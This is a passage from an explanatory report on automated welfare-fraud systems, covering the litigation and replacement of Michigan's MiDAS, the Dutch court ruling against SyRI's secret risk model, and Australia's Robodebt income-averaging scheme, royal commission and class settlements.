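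The deadline argument depended on when the six-month limit began. Bauserman filed nine months after the agency accused him but less than three months after it took his tax refund. In 2017 the Court of Appeals dismissed the case as late, and Stokes said the court had made the right decision, as WDET reported in *Unemployment Fraud Lawsuit Against State Dismissed by Court of Appeals*. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2019, holding that the six months begin when the state first takes the property. Another claimant, Karl Williams, still missed the deadline and lost his claim.

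The state argued against the constitutional claim on the ground that people already had a remedy in the appeals process under unemployment law. In July 2022 the Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. Justice Megan Cavanagh's majority opinion held that people can recover money from the state for a violation of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The majority found no such remedy here, because the appeals process decides whether a person should get benefits and does not compensate anyone for a seizure without a hearing. Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, dissented because he thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. Justice Elizabeth Clement dissented on narrower grounds. She objected that the claimants had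 not asked the court to replace the test lower courts had been using, and she would have applied that test to refuse damages. The ruling established only that such a claim could be brought, so Bauserman would still have had to prove his.

The case ended in a settlement, which Michigan's Court of Claims approved in late January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman filed his suit. About 3,000 people were to share $20 million, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That averages nearly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr writes that class members would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. The settlement covered far fewer people than the nearly 50,000 in the agency's review, probably in part because the deadline was short and many of the accused had never paid.

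### The suit against the software companies

For claimants who wanted damages from a federal court, the obstacle was the Eleventh Amendment to the US constitution. Judge Cleland had explained in the earlier case that it prevented him from ordering Michigan to refund money it had already taken. The amendment does not protect private companies in the same way, and in a separate case, *Cahoo*, claimants sued SAS Institute, a software company, among others. In 2019 an appeals court upheld part of the district court's main ruling, reversed part of it and sent the case back. The district court later denied further motions to dismiss, citing a rule that gives the proper plaintiff time to join a case before a judge dismisses it. None of these rulings decided whether the companies were liable for the false findings. The state paid both the refunds and the $20 million settlement.

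### MiDAS from 2015 to 2026

In June 2019 Governor Gretchen Whitmer put Steve Gray, the lawyer who had helped alert the Department of Labor, in charge of the unemployment agency. Two years later MiDAS was still running, although Bridge Michigan reported that it had few if any defenders left in Whitmer's administration. Gray said the agency had been working day and night to remove the roadblocks that kept people from getting benefits.

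In November 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement. It said in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) that the old architecture made it hard to process claims efficiently, especially when conditions changed as fast as they had in the pandemic. It signed the contract in April 2023 (*New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The agency planned to launch the new system, MiUI, for employers in December 2025 and for claimants in summer 2026 (*Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system*, 2025), but the dates slipped to February and November 2026. In October the state's attorney general sued the Trump administration for cancelling federal money for improvements to the unemployment system.

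The final shutdown was far more public than the halt of 2015, and claimants knew the hour in advance. At 4.30 pm on 2 November 2026 the agency closed its offices, phone lines and website for a week so that staff could permanently retire the web portal through which people used MiDAS, along with an older telephone service (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). MiUI opened on 9 November and completely replaced the old system (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

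During that week, staff moved current and historical claimant records into MiUI. Claimants have reason to ask how the agency checked the transfer, because lost and corrupted records from the previous transfer, in 2013, helped produce false fraud findings. Any finding from the MiDAS years that nobody had reversed presumably moved too.

The agency has promised "robust anti-fraud protections" in MiUI, and officials talk about automating standard procedures so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims. A claimant would want to know whether a wage mismatch counts as standard or complicated. Under the practices the state agreed to in 2017, it should go to a member of staff.

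## The Dutch SyRI system, stopped by a court with its models still secret

On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules under which the Dutch government ran SyRI, a system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. The government accepted the ruling. It had refused to show the court or the public the model that picked people out, and it did not publish the model when it stopped using SyRI. People flagged by SyRI might never find out, whereas claimants in Michigan received a bill when MiDAS accused them.

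The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication). In 2005 an earlier project, Waterproof, compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised this, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment that they called the black box. Parliament gave the technique its own legal basis from January 2014, under heavy political pressure to fight fraud, as the Leiden legal scholars Çapkurt and Schuurmans write in their note on the judgment.

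### From a neighbourhood to a list of names

According to The Hague District Court (2020), two or more public bodies, such as a city, the tax authority and the employee insurance agency UWV, asked the minister to run a SyRI project. They had to name the data, indicators and risk model they wanted to use. The ministry's inspectorate had validated only one model, for a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", so in practice the bodies picked a district. They could supply 17 kinds of data, including records of work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

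The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles benefit data for municipalities, combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the coded records with the risk model, which consisted of indicators, meaning facts that make some circumstance plausible. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for indicators that were less likely to occur. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a "potential hit".

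The real points and cut-off are secret, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the cut-off is 10, and a man receives social assistance as a single person. Very low water use at his address, which might mean that he lives with someone elsewhere, adds 4 points. A healthcare allowance at the rate for couples adds 7. Neither fact alone would produce a hit, but together they bring his score to 11. The government used both kinds of mismatch as examples in court.

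The foundation turned the codes for potential hits back into names and sent them to the inspectorate. Analysts there discarded the cases they could explain and issued a risk report on each of the others. A risk report meant that a person or company deserved investigation. It was not proof of fraud, and no agency could impose a penalty based on it alone. The ministry could keep the report in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

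The law required the minister to announce each project in the Government Gazette. Nobody had to tell residents individually that their data had gone into SyRI, or that a risk report on them existed. They could ask to see their entry in the register, but few would think to ask. In *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), Gemeente Rotterdam announced that it would put data on all households in two neighbourhoods into SyRI "anonymously", and that a team would investigate households with unexpected combinations of data. It did not say which data or which combinations, and it misnamed the system "Systeem Risico Inventarisatie". The data was not really anonymous, because the foundation kept a key for turning the codes back into names.

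### Five projects and 137 risk reports

The government launched five SyRI projects after the law took effect: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation, reports in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) that the authorities carried out only two of them and cancelled the others. This fits the ministry's publications, which include final reports only for Eindhoven and Capelle. AlgorithmWatch also cites research by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which found that SyRI had not detected any new fraud.

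Most of the official figures concern Capelle. They come from written questions by Buitenweg, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, and answers by Tamara van Ark, the state secretary, or junior minister, responsible for SyRI. In the first exchange, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), Buitenweg asked about press reports that 62 of 113 SyRI risk reports had turned up no violation. Van Ark replied that the 113 were files a joint team of agencies had investigated in Capelle, at addresses the agencies had chosen without SyRI, and that the team had found nothing wrong in 62 of them. SyRI had separately produced risk reports on 137 people, which led to a list of 41 addresses for the team. The 62 files therefore don't show how often SyRI was wrong.

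The same caution applies to the project's successes. *Wijkgerichte Aanpak. Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel*, the final report by the VNG Kenniscentrum Handhaving & Naleving (2018), an enforcement centre of the association of Dutch municipalities, lists 15 ended social assistance payments and €98,835 reclaimed by the municipality. Those are results of the whole project, not just those from the SyRI addresses. The team had started in April 2016 with tips from its own staff, because the foundation lacked the capacity to process Capelle and Eindhoven at once and the SyRI addresses came late.

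In October 2018, Buitenweg asked how many investigations had followed from the 41 addresses. Van Ark answered in December that the ministry had destroyed the project's data, as the rules required, and could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure. Yet the ministry had known about the project's report since March. In June 2019 it published what it took to be that report, which said that SyRI had led to no further investigation, mostly because the agencies already had the information or it was out of date.

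In a second exchange under the same title, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), Van Ark gave another explanation: the SyRI reports had played no part in the investigations because incorrectly filled-in data fields had hampered the matching. Both explanations could be true. In a third exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2020), she admitted that her ministry had mixed up two versions of the report and published a draft by mistake. The final version no longer contained the statement that SyRI had led to no investigation, and she could not find out why the text had changed. She confirmed that, as far as she could trace, no SyRI report in Capelle had led to an investigation.

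The final version is a little harder to reconcile with that. After mentioning the 113 files and the 41 SyRI addresses, it reports that the team passed six "of these" to the municipality and six to an outreach team for struggling residents. "These" could refer to either the files or the addresses.

The ministry released the report one day before de Volkskrant ran its story. Van Ark called the timing a coincidence, blamed staff changes for the delay and conceded that publishing earlier would have been better.

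### The argument for secrecy

In June 2018 two MPs, Verhoeven and Buitenweg, tabled a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis. They also wanted a technical audit to check for unintended effects such as discrimination. State Secretary Van Ark opposed both requests in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2018). She wrote that publishing the model would reveal how the inspectors worked, and offenders could adjust their behaviour. The ministry had already refused a freedom of information request on this ground. She added that disclosure outside the court and an audit would both harm the state's position in the lawsuit then under way against SyRI.

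AlgorithmWatch replied that inspectors had used many of the same signs before SyRI existed, so people already knew or expected them. One was low water use, and a fraudster seems unlikely to run a tap to hide an empty flat. The reply is good for water use but weaker for other indicators. Someone who knew that the software compared the addresses on two allowances could make the forms match. Knowing the cut-off would also help a fraudster.

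Fear of tipping off offenders is a poor reason to refuse an audit, because an auditor can examine a model without publishing it. Van Ark instead cited the lawsuit as her reason for refusing one. That left the inspectorate that wrote the risk reports responsible for validating SyRI.

### How the court applied Article 8

The lawsuit came from a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the privacy group Privacy First and the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten. The trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, such as the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference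 must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between what it achieves and how far it intrudes, and there must be no milder way to reach the same goal.

The court accepted much of the government's case. The judges agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud, and they accepted its uncontested estimates of about €153 million a year in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud as evidence of a pressing need. When the claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, the judges answered that a state does not have to prove in advance that an instrument works. They did not decide whether the rules were clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the rules failed the fair balance test anyway.

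Secrecy was a major factor in the ruling because it left the judges unable to check the government's other assurances. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning, while the government said it compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges could not establish which description was right because the government had given them neither the model nor any other information they could verify. They assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the rules would allow it.

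The secrecy affected everyone whose data went into SyRI. People with a risk report against them could hardly defend themselves without knowing what had counted against them, and people the model passed over could not check whether the agencies had been right to use their data. Nobody outside could test the model for discrimination. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. In a letter to the court, Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had compared this to inspectors "knocking on every door in a certain area". The judges did not think that choosing such districts was always disproportionate, but they saw a risk that the model would make biased connections, for instance with low income or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with it. The inspectorate's human check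 for errors did not reassure them, because the way its analysts made the final selection was also secret.

The judgment does not require every government to publish its fraud indicators. The judges wrote that the rules fell short without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate" for that. An independent body that reviewed each project beforehand might have been one such safeguard. Under the SyRI rules, each agency judged only whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The ministry did a data protection assessment of the legislation as a whole before the EU's current data protection law applied, but none for individual projects.

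### What the court granted and refused

The claimants had asked for a good deal more than they got.

| What the claimants asked the court to do | Result | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deprive the SyRI rules of binding effect | Yes, for the articles on SyRI itself | They breached Article 8 |
| Do the same for the general article on sharing data between agencies | No | Taken separately, this article did not breach Article 8 |
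| Order the government to disclose the models for Eindhoven and Capelle | No | The administrative courts have a procedure for this, and unlawful rules do not by themselves create a duty to disclose |
| Order the destruction of all SyRI data, with proof | No | The request was too general and depended on individual circumstances |
| Forbid the government to process people's data in SyRI | No ruling | The request concerned only two individuals, whose claims were inadmissible |

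The two individuals were writers who objected to SyRI. The judges refused to consider their claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data or probably would. Most residents would have struggled to show this, since the government did not tell people when SyRI processed their data.

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act, the law on the organisation of work and income agencies, and Chapter 5a of the decree under it had no binding effect. The declaration removed the permission SyRI needed and applied immediately, even if the government appealed. The practical result was much the same as an order to halt SyRI, but the ruling contains no such order, although AlgorithmWatch wrote that the court "ordered the immediate halt of SyRI".

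The declaration covers only the four successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent. The court's short summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, omits this limit. The limit probably makes little difference, because the judges noted elsewhere that Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands.

### Why SyRI is not the childcare benefits scandal

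SyRI did not cause the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. SyRI did not decide claims for childcare allowance or demand any money back. People often confuse the two. The tax authority also took part in SyRI, and both were in the news around 2020.

In Capelle, the tax authority's staff on the project team examined 12 allowances and ended nine. Their corrections came to €120,000, of which €105,000 was childcare allowance. The final report does not attribute those corrections to SyRI, and Van Ark answered that, as far as she could trace, they did not result from it.

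Some accounts also say SyRI made thousands of false fraud findings, which the judgment does not support. The judges reviewed the legislation rather than individual cases, and did not find that anyone had been wrongly accused. A risk report was a reason to investigate someone, not a finding of fraud, and the only published number of people with reports is Capelle's 137. Eindhoven would add more, but its list would have to be enormous to bring the total into the thousands, and everyone on it would have to have been penalised for the reports to count as false findings.

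SyRI processed the records of many thousands of people who never received a risk report. The court was concerned about this harm, which is serious but different from a false accusation.

### What the government told parliament afterwards

Parliament asked for a response the day after the ruling. Van Ark replied on 23 April 2020 in the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). She wrote that the government would not appeal, that nobody could still use SyRI "in its current form", and that the ministry would reject new requests without considering them. She also disclosed that no projects were running and that no requests had arrived for some time.

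Van Ark gave two reasons for letting the ruling stand. She accepted that the government had a special duty to protect privacy when it used new technology. She also wrote that SyRI had not proved to be an efficient, effective and useful tool for the agencies. She gave no figures to support this and did not mention Capelle.

Her letter does not mention the remaining data or any plan to publish the risk model, and it does not say whether the people with risk reports would be notified. For Capelle, it was too late to notify them because the ministry had already destroyed the reports. It had probably destroyed Eindhoven's as well, given the two-year limit on keeping them.

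Deletion left those people unable to find out what SyRI had concluded about them. They may have lost nothing else if nobody acted on the reports, but they have only the ministry's assurance that nobody did, and the ministry was relying on an incomplete record. In her 2018 answers, Van Ark had told Buitenweg that the Inlichtingenbureau destroyed the source files and coded files for both projects almost a year and a half late. The rules allowed it four weeks to destroy them.

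Van Ark also said she wanted to develop a new instrument with the agencies that had used SyRI. She did not say whether it would reuse SyRI's indicators. Reusing them would have been a reason to keep them secret.

### What replaced SyRI

Maranke Wieringa, who was researching municipal algorithms at Utrecht University, told AlgorithmWatch that the government might build a "SyRI 2.0" with the same design but more openness. She cited the earlier Waterproof project as a precedent. After it breached privacy law in 2007, the government passed legislation that made SyRI possible.

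The ruling prompted UWV to begin reviewing its internal fraud systems and many municipal councils to start questioning local systems similar to SyRI, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

The claimants were more worried about a bill on data-sharing partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". In a May 2020 letter to the cabinet, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, 2020), they argued that by not appealing, the government had accepted the ruling that SyRI lacked proper limits and effective protection against abuse and arbitrariness. Parliament gave the bill final approval in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. It gives a legal basis to partnerships that pool data on matters such as organised and financial crime. The law succeeds SyRI in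 permitting the same kind of pooling, but it does not revive SyRI's risk model or cover the benefit-fraud teams that used it.

Dutch municipalities are increasingly using algorithms, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025). The study, written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, covers how the ten largest cities follow data protection law and draws partly on the national public register of algorithms.

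The closest thing to a continuation of SyRI is the work of the intervention teams around it. The court had left Section 64, the general article on data sharing, in force, and Van Ark told parliament that the teams would carry on. According to minutes of their national steering group, which the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2022) published, planned information sessions about SyRI were no longer relevant and would deal with privacy instead. The teams could manage without SyRI because they had rarely used it. Only 22 of their 160 projects between 2008 and 2014 involved SyRI or its precursors. From January 2021 to July 2022 the city of Venlo ran a project that it called a "wijkgerichte aanpak" (neighbourhood-oriented approach), according to Gemeente Venlo's *Eindrapport Wijkgerichte Aanpak Venlo* (2023). SyRI's only validated model had the same name, but the approach is older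 than the SyRI law and does not need software to choose addresses.

The ministry later commissioned the research firm Pro Facto to study these teams. *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) examined four projects in detail and found that the teams paid a lot of attention to privacy but had too few measures against discrimination, and did not check well enough before, during or after a project whether it put some groups at a disadvantage. It also found that the agencies in a project could not see how their partners selected the personal data to share. The judges had made much the same objection in 2020, that each agency assessed only its own files and nobody independent assessed the whole.

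## Australia's Robodebt, examined by a royal commission

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government debt recovery scheme that officials called Online Compliance Intervention, among other names. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. It collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives these totals and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

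Much more is public about Robodebt than about SyRI, because a later government appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Catherine Holmes led it from August 2022. She heard 115 witnesses, and the government gave her more than 958,000 documents. Her July 2023 overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lets readers compare what officials knew each year with what they told the public.

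### How averaging created debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's income support depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so someone who has no work one fortnight gets help for it. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments service Centrelink. The tax office had a less detailed figure, the total from each employer for a period of up to a full financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

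Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Her job then ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly declaring zero earnings each time. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. Assume, for illustration, that the rules cut benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. In each fortnight on benefit, she now appears to have earned A$350 above the threshold and been overpaid A$175. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$2,275, although she owes nothing. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring her bill to A$2,502.50.

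The fortnights when she worked cannot offset the error, because she received no benefit then and there is nothing to credit. Michigan's MiDAS system made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It can go wrong even for someone on benefit all year. Suppose the full benefit is A$500, so that under the same rule it falls to zero at earnings of A$1,150. A man who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is correctly paid nothing and then A$500. Averaging puts his earnings at A$1,000 in each fortnight, which would entitle him to A$75 each time, or A$150 altogether, so he appears to owe A$350. Casual workers' earnings often vary in this way.

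### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

A gap between tax records and declared earnings is a fair reason to look at a file, and DHS had used tax data this way for years. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and asked the person about the gap. If that did not settle it, the officer required the employer to supply proper pay details.

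Under Robodebt, DHS treated the employer's total as good evidence unless the recipient proved otherwise. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later budgets added more years. DHS wanted the process to run online with as little staff time as possible, because the expected savings depended on it. Its letter gave people an income figure and told them to explain the difference on a website. DHS averaged the figure if the person agreed with it, did not reply or could not explain the difference.

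The woman in the example could see the correct employer and total of A$13,000 in the letter and confirm both. Nobody warned people like her that DHS would then spread the money over the whole year and bill them.

Disagreeing was hard because DHS was asking about jobs from up to five years earlier, while its own website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. DHS deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. It sent them to the postal address or online account it had on record, which many former recipients no longer used.

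Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots contacted DHS, so it could expect to average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

DHS had not worked out its legal power to send the letters either. It wrote "You need to tell us" in them, but did not issue them as formal notices under the law that allowed it to demand information. The 10 per cent penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, which averaged income cannot provide.

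### The legal warning of 2014 and the Cabinet proposal of 2015

DHS ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law behind them. When DHS first proposed the idea in late 2014, DSS lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. DSS policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. DSS kept raising the need for a change in the law through January and February 2015, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account of the commission's findings in the legal magazine LSJ.

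That February, DHS officials sent ministers a minute reporting the DSS view that the plan would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned the legal problem. Officials stated in it that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income, and they did not mention averaging. Holmes found the statement about income false. She did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed enough to make it true. The number of planned reviews was still 866,857. A new law would have had to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to years before, and Holmes expected that parliament and the public would have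 resisted it. The government adopted the plan in the May 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Morrison told the commission that he respected the professionalism of public servants and expected them to deliver the policy once he had set its direction. Holmes thought this did not excuse him. Morrison knew that the plan relied on averaging and that DSS had called for legislation, and she found that he "chose not to inquire" why the advice had apparently reversed. In her view, he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

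### What officials told the Ombudsman in 2017

DHS tried the online system on about 1,000 people in 2016, then sent out 20,000 notices a week from September. By Christmas the media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. In December the Australian Council of Social Services, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services to explain why averaging produced inaccurate debts. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

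Some of DHS's lawyers had doubts by then. On 10 January 2017, Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside legal advice, as reported in InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). In public, ministers maintained that the system had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of his power.

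The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that covered whether the scheme was legal. DSS then obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, who advised that DHS could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" when a person had been given the chance to supply better figures and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this. DSS gave the Ombudsman the new opinion but withheld the 2014 one.

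When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion but claimed that DHS had since removed the legal concern by changing the process to let people correct the tax office figures. DHS had planned to let them do so from the start. The Ombudsman nevertheless reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and decided not to question whether the law permitted averaging. For the next two years ministers and officials cited this report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but DHS persuaded the office to leave it out of a further report in 2019.

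The "last resort" argument was the officials' most reasonable defence, since an agency cannot give up whenever a recipient ignores its letters. But the Act makes a debt depend on what the person actually earned, and not replying is no evidence of earnings, particularly when the letter may have gone to an old address. DHS could also have required the employer to provide pay records, as its staff used to do, but this would have cost money.

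### Tribunal rulings and an unfinished legal opinion

People could contest a Robodebt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several of its members set debts aside because average income could not prove what somebody had actually earned. The same reasoning applied to thousands of other people whose debts were calculated this way.

The head of DSS had a legal duty to apply government policy with due regard to such rulings, and DHS had agreed to refer important ones to DSS so that it could consider an appeal. DHS disagreed with the rulings and should have referred them. Instead it did what the tribunal directed in each case, usually by looking for other evidence, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so they were easier to ignore, and recipients preparing an appeal could not find out that others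 had already won with the same argument.

In mid-2018 DHS did refer one ruling to DSS. The tribunal member had drawn on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, that set out several legal objections to averaging. DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion and received a draft in August 2018. The firm advised that the government could not work out someone's entitlement by averaging what employers had reported to the tax office.

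DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months. It also did not urgently tell DHS, which was still sending the bills. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the commission's view that, had DSS shared the opinion, DHS should have gone earlier to the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions.

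### The Amato case and the end of averaging

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Unlike the tribunal members, a judge could make a public ruling that the government would find hard to ignore. In March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, advised DHS that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt because her income had varied from fortnight to fortnight. DHS recalculated the debt using other evidence instead of defending the method in court, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case without a ruling. At the law office's suggestion, it also began seeking the Solicitor-General's advice.

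Accounts differ on what Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, knew that winter. Ffrench, a DHS official, testified that he briefed Robert in person on 4 July about the draft advice and the approach to the Solicitor-General. In passages of the commission's report reprinted by the blog North Coast Voices, Holmes notes that Renee Leon, the head of DHS, had marked the advice for an oral briefing so that fewer people would see it than if the briefing were written.

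In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. DHS withheld the advice from DSS for six weeks. Leon testified that Robert dismissed the advice when she presented it. Robert denied dismissing it, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023).

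Robert also defended publicly supporting the scheme while privately doubting it. He told Holmes that his personal opinion might be wrong, and that a minister has to uphold government policy until proper legal advice arrives. She asked whether this included misrepresenting policies to the public, and he said he "wouldn't put it that way". His argument may be valid for the months before September 2019, since a minister who aired every private doubt could not serve in a Cabinet, but it can't justify carrying on once the Solicitor-General had given legal advice.

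On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on the tax office data. Soon afterwards it formally settled Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared that an official could not be satisfied that a debt existed on the basis of averaged income alone. The public therefore learned within weeks when averaging had stopped and why it was unlawful, but only learned about three years later, through the royal commission, how many lawyers had warned the departments and how early.

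The November announcement ended only the use of an average as sufficient proof of a debt. The government kept comparing benefit records with tax data. In 2023 Holmes recommended that it take legal advice on whether every stage of the data exchanges then running between the two agencies was lawful.

### Refunds and cancelled debts

Amato's case did not by itself return money to anyone else. On the day of the announcement, other recipients started a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. One of their claims was for unjust enrichment, a principle under which someone who receives money with no legal right to it must return it, even if they acted in good faith. The government had cut people's current benefits, taken their tax refunds or drawn on their bank accounts to collect debts that the law did not recognise. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised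 that the government was bound to lose this claim.

The government then announced that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any unpaid amounts. Averaging had stopped at least six months earlier. Holmes put the refunds at A$746 million for some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. People qualified whether or not they had complained or appealed.

She also put the total of written-off debts at A$1.751 billion. The two figures can't be added together, because the government had demanded only about A$1.763 billion in total. The A$1.751 billion seems to include the debts that people had already paid. On Justice Beach's totals, about A$1 billion was still unpaid.

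Refunds returned the money the government had taken, but they did not compensate people who had missed rent or borrowed at high interest while the government held it, or who had become ill from the stress.

### Two class settlements

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and a Federal Court judge approved the terms on 11 June 2021. It paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Only people from whom the government had recovered money received a share, so those who had spent months fighting a debt and never paid it got nothing.

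The royal commission published many documents that had not been available to the claimants' lawyers in 2021. These documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, claimants must show that an official acted beyond their legal power and knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it. They must also show that the official meant to harm people, knew harm was likely or was recklessly indifferent to the risk, and that actual damage followed. In September 2024 Nathan Knox and David Mandell asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement on the basis of the new evidence.

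The government agreed to a new settlement in July 2025, which Attorney-General Rowland announced that September in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the first settlement, which was less than a quarter of that amount. It also provides A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the settlement. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Because the parties had settled, he did not have to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance, but he thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the years from 2017, when the problems were well known, than for 2015.

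The amount a person can get depends on what happened to their debt.

| Group | What happened | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaging produced all or part of the debt, but the government recovered nothing | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| 2 | Averaging produced the whole debt, and the government recovered some or all of it | A$1,750, no proof needed |
| 3(a) | The government later recalculated the debt properly and had taken more than the new amount | A$1,750, no proof needed |
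| 3(b) | The government recalculated the debt and had taken no more than the new amount | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| 4 | The person answered the letter, and DHS based the debt on the income details they gave | None |
| 5 | Someone close to a person whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and who became mentally ill as a result | None, but they can claim individually |

People in groups 1 to 3 can turn down the fixed payment and ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer and requires evidence. The assessment can cover financial losses, a recognised psychiatric illness (up to A$50,000), and other harm that followed from a financial or physical loss (up to A$20,000). Aggravated damages, which compensate for especially bad treatment, have no cap.

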